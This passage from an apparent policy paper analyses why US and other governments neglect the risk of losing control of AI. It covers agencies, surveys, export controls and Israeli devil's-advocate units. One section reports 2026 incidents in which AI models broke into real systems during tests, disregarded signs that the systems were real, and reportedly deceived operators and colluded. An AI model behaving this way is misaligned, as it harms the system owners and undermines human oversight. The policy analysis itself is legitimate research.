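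In June 2026 the center reportedly received an order to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) argued that open results help other researchers, and that the center had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where DeepSeek's models were insecure. He did not mention loss of control. He may have emphasized China because his colleagues care about it most. His letter suggests that the center could win political support more easily by testing a rival country's models than by finding dangers in American ones.

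Classifying some results may be sensible, since a detailed account of how a model hacks could help attackers, but this is a weaker reason to withhold every result. If outsiders cannot see what the center found, they cannot tell whether an official ignored a warning, so secrecy lowers *a*, the chance that someone traces a disaster to that official.

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding, which suggests that the company doesn't want to avoid all scrutiny, though it might prefer a friendly federal tester to stricter rules.

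The center has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the post within days of his appointment in April 2026. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head while keeping his main job.

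Neither departure is evidence that officials suffer for looking soft on a rival. The reported objection to Burns concerned an American company, and MeriTalk gives no reason for Fall's resignation. But the turnover could weaken accountability. If the chance of disaster is 2.5 percent a year, as in the earlier example, a director who stays for three months has about a 0.6 percent chance of being in charge when it happens. Even if everyone then blamed the director, the expected blame would be about 0.06, far below the ordinary burden of 0.5 for taking a precaution.

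### The White House takes a larger role

Control of the center has been moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would work for Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men in April to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer. Both accounts could be true, but they give different impressions of whether Commerce was sharing control willingly.

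In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News reported that critics worried this would let politics influence the center's findings, while others thought it might give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. If the center missed a dangerous model, the informal arrangement could let Commerce and the White House blame each other, because the center would still belong to Commerce on paper while its staff reported to the White House.

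Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead. Trump did not set out the force's powers or any oversight role (The News International 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*).

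Clayton is therefore the most obvious person to ask about a runaway AI system, but Trump gave him the goal of American leadership, which he could fully achieve without doing anything about loss of control. The White House has separately commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisory council, which can only recommend action.

### How threat assessments rank the danger

The director of national intelligence publishes an unclassified assessment of threats to the United States every year. The main passage on AI in the *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025) is in the chapter on China. It describes China's strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030 and its work on surveillance, intelligent weapons and fake news. The danger in this passage is what a rival might do with AI.

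The 2026 edition has a separate section on AI, in which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) says it is essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use them. It adds that military and intelligence uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before agencies deploy them widely. It still names China as the most capable competitor. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme throughout the assessment.

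So the agencies can mention loss of control in an official document without obvious embarrassment. But the two remarks are closer to advice than to intelligence judgments. In the assessment, the agencies don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, what form it might take or what its warning signs would be. By contrast, they project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

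The difference has ordinary explanations. Analysts can count missile factories and watch flight tests, while experts disagree about whether AI will ever be able to escape control. The assessment also focuses on threats in the next year, although the agencies made an exception for the missile projection. And intelligence agencies exist mainly to study foreigners. NSPM-11 prioritizes collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States and has no matching instruction for American AI. That division is sensible if another agency studies American models closely, but that job falls to the $10 million center.

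### How the Pentagon ranks speed and alignment

The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 addresses the trade-off between speed and caution more directly. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The strategy does not define "alignment". Researchers would take it to mean that an AI system pursues the aims its users intend, but managers also use the word for agreement between offices. The sentence appears in a passage about the pace of adoption, and elsewhere the strategy uses "aligned" to mean consistent with government policy. The researchers' meaning is more natural in a document about AI models, and it would mean that the Pentagon had openly decided to tolerate some misalignment. If the word instead refers to agreement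 between offices, the sentence would be a complaint about bureaucracy.

The Pentagon's AI strategy gives each of seven priority projects a single accountable leader, who must report every month on progress, including how quickly the project deploys AI. The Pentagon wants to have new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the policies that could block deployment.

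This is one of the best documentary examples of unequal accountability in the AI case, although the inequality is between speed and caution rather than between hawks and doves. A project leader who delays a deployment to investigate odd behavior will have a worse number to report within weeks. The strategy has no comparable monthly measure of how controllable the system is. In the model's terms, *K*, what an official personally loses by acting on the hazard, has gone up, while nothing has raised the expected blame for ignoring it.

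A Pentagon official could defend the ranking by arguing that rivals are adopting AI quickly, so slowness puts soldiers' lives at risk. That may be true for a tool that sorts supply requests, but it is less convincing for agents that help plan attacks, which are also among the seven projects. The strategy applies the same ranking to both. NSPM-11, issued five months later, requires steerable and controllable systems, so the Pentagon now has competing instructions on speed and control. In November it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), tasks the office with putting such tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale" and does not mention controllability.

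### The British and South Korean institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at about the same time as the American one, and placed it in the department for science and technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and emphasized cyberattacks, weapons and crime. Despite this shift, which resembled the American one, the British institute kept working on loss of control. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can copy themselves to other computers without permission, and that summer it helped launch a £15 million fund for alignment research. The institute cannot block a model's release, and it relies on companies to cooperate.

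South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics laboratory. The science ministry listed loss of control, misuse and technical failures among the risks the institute would study. A law that took effect in January 2026 gives the institute a legal basis and requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout the models' lives and report the results to the science minister. On paper, this arrangement comes closer than the British or American one to naming someone who must answer for a failure. The law is so new that there is little evidence of whether it has made the minister pay more attention to the hazard.

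Britain and South Korea gave the work to science ministries, whose officials do not also handle military threats from rival countries. The United States also chose a civilian agency, the Commerce Department, so that choice cannot explain why the American center has done worse. Differences in funding and steady political support are more likely reasons. Britain and South Korea are also less likely to see themselves as competing with China to lead in AI, which may make it easier for their officials to raise loss of control.

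### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to clarify responsibilities, but none had become law by early December 2026. The simplest proposal, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make the testing center a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. A president could then no longer abolish it alone, but the center would still have no authority over a dangerous model if its duties stayed the same.

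The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require tests of certain models before companies deploy them, but it is mainly about discrimination. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines rules for transparency and security testing of the most advanced models.

Three newer proposals go further and would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers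 liable for unintended harm their models cause to others.

A regulator with the power to block a model could be blamed for both kinds of mistake. If it approved a model that later escaped, investigators could trace the approval to the official who signed it. If it blocked a safe one, the company would complain immediately and could claim that the delay had helped China. The first mistake is rarer and might not come to light for years, so a regulator that feared blame might still approve too much. Commerce also exists largely to help American business. Wilson describes how agencies give too few resources to tasks far from their core mission, which is a reason to expect a safety regulator within Commerce to struggle for staff unless Congress protects its budget.

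### Turf, mission or presidential choice

Presidential choice best explains which agency has these duties. Biden gave Commerce the job of testing models for autonomy, and Trump removed it, although departments had much the same missions and the same reasons to protect their authority under both presidents. The permanent interests of agencies do not easily explain so quick a change.

Agencies' missions help explain why Trump's order concentrates on one part of the hazard, hacking, which the NSA and CISA already knew how to measure and defend against. They also explain the attention to foreign AI in the threat assessments. They are less helpful in explaining the Treasury's role, since software flaws are not an obvious part of its work. The reason may be that hackers often target banks, or that Bessent is close to the president and leads on AI talks with China.

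There is little evidence of a fight over jurisdiction. The main sign of one is an unnamed White House official's complaint about coordination, but a Commerce official said Lutnick invited the White House to take part. Agencies may also have fought over drafts of the order in private. The president approved the division of duties by signing the order, but others may have designed it. Advisers can make many of these choices, and David Sacks, according to the earlier report, altered the order before approving it.

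Fear of blame could also explain the president's choice, since spreading responsibility among many offices is one of the strategies Hood describes for avoiding blame. But giving the whole job to a single weak agency would protect a president too, by providing a scapegoat. If the theory can explain both arrangements, the division of duties cannot be evidence for it. Records of what Trump's advisers said when they decided to leave out the autonomy tests would be much more useful.

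## What officials say about AI risk and how agencies have acted

The incentive argument is about officials who take the danger of runaway AI seriously and still do little, since those who think it is a fantasy could ignore it without fearing blame. Testing the argument therefore means comparing what officials privately believe with what their agencies do.

### What practitioners said in confidence

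The best evidence of what officials privately believe is a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers from 111 people between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Pentagon, 36 percent at the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President.

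The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreports the median as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.

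Respondents thought mass death much less likely. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Perhaps most think humanity could lose control of AI without mass death, or perhaps many counted brief and local failures as loss of control. Either way, 33 percent is not their estimate of the chance of the worst scenarios.

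The press release leads with the finding that a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. That majority is about 34 people, or 61 percent of the 56 who gave concrete answers to both questions. Respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. Of the 56, 45 percent chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, so they clearly considered the risk too high. Another 16 percent chose the same range for both, so some of them may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

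When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72 percent put adversarial misuse of AI, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI, the closest of the leading answers to loss of control, tied for third at 39 percent with security flaws in AI systems. This ranking poses a problem for the incentive argument, because respondents answered in confidence, with no superior to impress, and still put dangers involving an enemy first. Agencies may concentrate on enemies because their staff think that is right.

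The respondents were not especially hawkish about arms control, however. Of those asked, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue it for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 percent were opposed. That question did not cover AI escaping control. On speed versus safety in AI development generally, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. Only 10 percent would prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

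None of the 58 published findings addresses whether officials fear for their careers. The nearest evidence comes from written answers about what holds back military use of AI, in which many respondents blamed a culture of risk aversion. One wrote that "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure". That sounds like fear of blame, but it would slow officials in adopting AI rather than in guarding against it. The Pentagon's monthly reports on deployment speed look like an attempt to overcome this caution.

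### How far the survey can be trusted

The think tank sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it, even with a $150 payment. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey is therefore little guide to the views of officials who, like the hypothetical deputy, deal with AI as one issue among many.

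The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that supporters did not determine the conclusions. According to the foreword, the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction. However, a larger sample does not correct for who agrees to take part.

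Some of the numbers are also shaky. Seventeen respondents gave forecasts that contradicted themselves, such as naming a later year for a 10 percent chance of an event than for a 50 percent chance. Friedman found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that a statement they are asked about is true, so the median of 33 percent may be too high. Sixteen people answered in interviews, where they may have found it harder to admit that they didn't care.

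The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins by AI models, so the respondents were not reacting to that news.

### The June export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, which led to the June executive order on voluntary access to new models. The Commerce Department acted much more forcefully on June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the order. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to block every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut both down for all customers to make sure it complied. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

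The government did not publish its reasons for the order, but officials explained them anonymously in Axios' *They screwed us*. The day before the order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get around the models' safeguards. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat.

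In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the letter gave no details, and that the technique it had seen demonstrated found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

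Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely basis for the order. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license. The department has often used this power for chip sales to China, but it had never used it so broadly. By July 1, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

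OpenAI got milder treatment. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26, and the administration approved a wider release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

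The government can therefore act against an AI danger within a day, at great expense to a leading American company, so officials do not neglect AI risk in general. But the officials who explained the June order were worried about people misusing the models and about a customer with ties to China, and did not mention the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes.

An export control also can't make an official look soft on a rival, because it targets foreigners. In the earlier model, such a precaution carries no extra penalty for softness, so officials should be much more willing to take it than one that requires a deal with Beijing. The June order fits that prediction, but it fits equally well with a sincere belief that misuse is the more urgent danger, which most of the survey's respondents seem to hold.

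### Models that broke into real systems

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30 and a fourth by early September. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on August 4, and WIRED described one involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to reports by CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

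How alarming these incidents were depends partly on interpretation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behavior misaligned. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the summer's incidents as a whole as including deception of human operators and secret collusion, but they also ask how much of the behavior came from badly specified test instructions. The developers evidently could still stop their models, so none of the incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

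Congress and the states responded fairly quickly. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Advocacy groups wanted a federal investigation. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies warned in an open letter that AI development could move faster than people can understand and control it, and asked the government to support international work on ways to pace it.

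The White House responded mostly in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in early August, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as ad hoc. That month, the administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary access to new models but declined to publish it.

### The September accord

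On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against unintended system access, the kind of problem that had occurred that summer.

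Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law, and some of them describe what the companies already did or had promised before. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. So on the day of the signing, company directors and auditors, rather than government officials, had clear duties under it.

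In June, the government issued a binding order the day after a warning about misuse of one company's models. By contrast, it took ten weeks to produce a voluntary accord after models from several companies had broken into real systems. This difference is roughly what one would expect if officials found it easier to act when a danger involved a rival state.

But the two cases differ in other ways. An export control would have done little about accidents inside a company's own tests. The companies had disclosed most of the incidents themselves, and punishing them might have discouraged others from doing the same. A binding order against every company involved would also have stopped much of the American AI industry, whereas the June order applied to one company that already had bad relations with the administration.

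### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Those relations had broken down over a contract. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own contract for work on classified systems at about the same time.

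The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The June memorandum's limits on suppliers reflect the same worry. Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

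Small majorities of the practitioners in the survey agreed with Anthropic's limits on the use of AI. Fifty-six percent said lethal autonomy without human authorization should be off limits, and 52 percent said the same of mass surveillance. The Pentagon was punishing a company for limits that many people with national security experience favor in private, though they may also have thought that the government, not a supplier, should set them. Several members of Congress proposed writing similar restrictions into law, and in July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Ninety-six percent of the survey's respondents agreed that a human must make that decision.

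Loyalty to the administration, or a principle about who commands the military's tools, explains the Pentagon's conduct better than fear of falling behind China does. According to a headline alongside *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026), parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute. An agency interested only in staying ahead of China would not willingly give up one of the best hacking models available.

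Officials may still have learned something about blame from the dispute. After the June order, an administration official told Axios about colleagues who had defended Anthropic: "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance." The official said they were now questioning that and that the company had "screwed us". People who vouch for a safety-minded company can evidently be embarrassed by it, though in this case for trusting an American firm rather than for being soft on a rival.

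### What each explanation predicts

The incentive argument has four main alternative explanations in the case of AI. They include commercial pressure instead of shared psychological bias, because the research on bias is mostly about human adversaries.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Officials worry in private but stay quiet at work; agencies act mainly on dangers tied to a rival | Officials press for precautions against runaway AI and do not suffer for it |
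| Honest uncertainty | Officials say the same in private and in public, and pay for research that could settle the question | Agencies neglect the research as well |
| Lack of expertise | Agencies rely on outsiders' warnings and act erratically | Agencies have capable experts and ignore them |
| Commercial pressure | Rules get weaker when companies object | Agencies impose costs that companies oppose |
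| Presidential preference | Policy follows the president's wishes | Agencies act against his stated wishes |

Honest uncertainty has good support in the research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight AI properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and unauthorized self-copying. Three authors independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered it fully, and would hold outside the laboratory, and disagreements were settled by majority vote.

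Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a phrase that describes the strength of the evidence rather than how likely loss of control is. Strategic deception had the broadest support, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or only responding to an artificial prompt. Two studies of self-replication had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world.

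The review covers models only up to mid-2025, which is already old in this field, and it omits the summer's incidents even though it appeared after them. It also leaves out the gradual handover of decisions to AI, which worried 39 percent of the survey's respondents. Three of the review's six authors list the Future of Life Institute among their affiliations, so the survey and the review are not fully independent. If anything, this affiliation makes the review's modest verdict more credible, since the institute campaigns about the dangers of AI.

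An official who read this review could reasonably oppose drastic action. But anyone who was uncertain and wanted to find out would support sustained spending on better tests, as Uuk and colleagues recommend. Of the practitioners, 74 percent gave model testing one of the top two scores on a five-point scale for effectiveness against catastrophic risk, a higher share than for any other measure. The government has nevertheless kept its own testing center small. Uncertainty can explain why the government has not restricted the technology more, but not why it has spent so little on reducing that uncertainty.

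**Lack of expertise** fits the June order especially well. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks on testing Fable's safeguards and received explicit approval to deploy the model. The government then reversed itself after a call from the head of another company, and did so again within three weeks. Sources told Axios that officials had acted hastily and used a broad measure where they needed a precise one. In their written answers, the practitioners repeatedly complain that the government cannot check companies' claims for itself.

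The government can't blame its mistakes entirely on a shortage of experts, because the shortage is partly its own choice. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said there had been "no hiring of experts" because officials had been dismissive of the risks, according to PYMNTS. Khan is not a neutral observer of the administration that replaced the one he advised. But the White House did turn away a qualified person when it removed the testing center's director over his work at Anthropic.

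Commercial pressure helped shape the June executive order. A draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but the signed version allows 30. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Trump delayed signing after industry pushback, including from David Sacks. According to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, White House staff had believed Sacks supported the order. The September accord also places few demands on the companies that signed it.

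Companies may prefer light rules, but this explanation fails badly for the export controls, which took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's account. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic asked for a legal process that could block its own models, and the day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

**Presidential preference** explains more of the record than any other factor. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump canceled the signing of the first version of the order in May because he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. On the day of the accord, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. The resulting policy relies on voluntary promises and requires no license, which is close to what he said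 he wanted.

Two facts fit this view poorly. First, WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump signed the order only after senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework forever. They successfully argued for a precaution he had just rejected. This also counts against the idea that fear silences everyone, although the precaution dealt with hacking and the aides had the standing to make the case. Second, the June letter contradicted the president's hands-off policy, and it is unclear whether he approved it himself. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

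Presidential preference also overlaps with fear of blame as an explanation for officials' silence. An official who stays quiet because the president wants speed may be loyally carrying out an elected leader's policy, or may fear ending up like the director of the testing center. Outside observers can't tell which, because in both cases the official would start talking about loss of control as soon as the president did.

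Fear of blame is consistent with the general pattern. People with long government experience think the danger is real and report that no mechanism exists for acting on a warning sign, and no agency is responsible for preventing loss of control. The survey's press release notes that respondents' support for regulation has not led to broad public calls for it. But that support comes from the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 93 percent of whom favored some kind of standard, and nobody checked what they had said in public.

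Private concern without action is consistent with the incentive argument but does not prove it, because there are many other possible explanations. Some respondents have left government and could not act. Others may have spoken up at work and failed to persuade their colleagues. Officials can also think a danger is real but rank it below several others, as most of these respondents apparently do.

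The survey data could provide a better test. The published figures combine serving and former officials, but the think tank has invited other researchers to work with its data, and they could compare the two groups' answers. With only about 97 respondents who have government experience, any difference would have to be large to show up. If serving officials were just as worried as former ones, the next step would be a new survey asking both groups whether they had ever raised loss of control in a meeting or a memo, and what happened when they did.

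## Tests of devil's advocates and risk registers

A devil's advocate is a person or unit that an agency assigns to argue against its prevailing judgment. An official who keeps quiet about a danger that others don't want to hear about might speak up if disagreeing were part of the job. A risk register is meant to prevent neglect. A government lists serious hazards of every kind, including those not caused by an enemy, and makes a department responsible for each.

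### How the Israeli unit works

Before the October 1973 war, analysts in Israel's military intelligence directorate wrongly thought Egypt and Syria were unlikely to attack. After the war, the directorate created the best-known devil's-advocate unit. Its nickname, *ipcha mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite stands to reason".

In its most formal papers, the unit takes a judgment of the directorate's research division and argues for the opposite one, with evidence and reasoning like those in any other intelligence paper. The head of the unit need not believe the argument, but if senior officers find it plausible, they are supposed to re-examine the original judgment. Even, Kashi and Israel, three former officers who worked on such dissents, describe this procedure in *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"). INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the same book,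 mentions that many assessments are too vague to attack. An analyst who writes "could" to avoid blame therefore also prevents the devil's advocate from challenging the assessment.

A devil's advocate unit needs access to secret intelligence, or it can only speculate. It needs to report directly to leaders, because the officers it criticizes could otherwise suppress its papers. Its staff need careers that do not depend on those officers. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes a unit that met most of these needs. Its officers were experienced and respected, and their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and all major decision makers. Any analyst elsewhere in the directorate could also write a "different opinion" memo without criticism from senior officers.

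Kuperwasser ran the research division until 2006, so he was describing his own organization. He also says that analysts seldom wrote such memos, perhaps because the official assessments already included their views. Analysts who feared annoying a superior would also have written few memos.

In the earlier model, the staff of a devil's advocate unit have a lower *K*, the personal penalty for acting on a danger, because nobody can call them cranks for doing what the army pays them to do. But leaders can dismiss a warning more easily if they know that its author had to write one.

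### Lebanon and the missing missile

In the late 1990s Israeli troops occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where they were fighting the militia Hezbollah. Military intelligence expected that a withdrawal without Syria's agreement would bring more attacks on Israel itself. In March 1998 Shmuel Even, who headed its devil's advocate unit, argued the opposite, reasoning that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted Israel to leave for years and would not risk provoking its return. The intelligence chiefs discussed his papers and rejected them. His successor, Shlomo Kashi, kept making the case. Both men lacked secret reports to support them and had to argue from each side's interests, and their opponents often used this against them.

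The office of the new prime minister, Ehud Barak, was more receptive. Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell in the following years, though Hezbollah abducted soldiers that October and the two sides fought a war in 2006. Barak was already determined to leave by July 2000, so the papers helped a leader who agreed with them. But the papers were a dovish dissent inside an army that opposed withdrawal, and Kashi was still running the unit six years later.

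Kashi's next important warning was hawkish. In April 2003, while teaching a class, he asked whether Hezbollah had missiles that could hit Israeli ships. The prevailing answer was no. Kashi pointed out that Iran made such missiles, gave Hezbollah almost everything it asked for, and was unlikely to refuse a request for them. He then searched the files and found several reports of the missiles, some of which indicated a type called the C-802. He wrote to naval intelligence, whose analysts drafted but never sent a reply saying that Iran would not give such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist organization. On July 14, 2006, a missile hit the warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew.

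At the army's inquiry, naval intelligence officers partly blamed a lack of information. Kashi had not been called as a witness, but he asked to attend and told the meeting about his letter. The officers then had to redo the intelligence part of the investigation. The letter had not protected the ship, but it made the failure easier to trace. In the model's terms, a written dissent raises *a*, the chance that someone traces a disaster to an official who ignored the danger. Shmuel Even and colleagues acknowledge that their stories give only one side.

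### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023 the unit had lost much of its standing. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) reports that the army had cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. An earlier head of military intelligence had made the unit a civilian body, which may have freed its staff from worrying about promotion but probably reduced their influence among officers.

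The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He circulated papers on September 21 and 26, and made the same argument in meetings on September 26 and 27. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving toward normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. The papers went to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, but nobody acted on the warning.

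This account relies on a letter that the officer wrote two months after the attack. He had predicted a confrontation rather than a mass invasion. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded leaders who were so sure of their view. It would help to know how many of the unit's other warnings were false alarms, but Shmuel Even and colleagues argue that the unit shouldn't be judged by how often it is right. If it were usually right, they say, the army should replace the whole research division with it, and being right a few times justifies its small cost. That is a fair argument for keeping the unit, but it doesn't help a busy general tell which warnings to heed.

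Elsewhere in the army, people had reason to fear giving a *hawkish* warning. A senior commander threatened a border sentry with court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". The head of the research division needed permission to send the prime minister a warning letter, and had not sent it when Hamas attacked. Shapira, in *הקול הנעלם* ("The Missing Voice"), also warns of silencing and aggression toward unusual opinions in the directorate. These cases seriously weaken the idea that officials fear only looking soft on an enemy, but not the broader idea that they avoid whatever their superiors punish.

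*The operation in Gaza required immediate foresight* (Milshtein, 2025) reports that the Israeli army has since raised the unit to an autonomous brigade with wider powers. A bill to create a second unit under the prime minister passed its first vote by 56 to 36 in November 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *Bill creating new intelligence oversight body passes preliminary Knesset reading*. The bill would bar the security cabinet from approving a military operation without the new unit's analysis, according to the same newspaper's *MKs push bill to create new intelligence oversight body under Netanyahu*. The new unit would have direct access to the prime minister, but it would also depend on a politician who might prefer certain answers.

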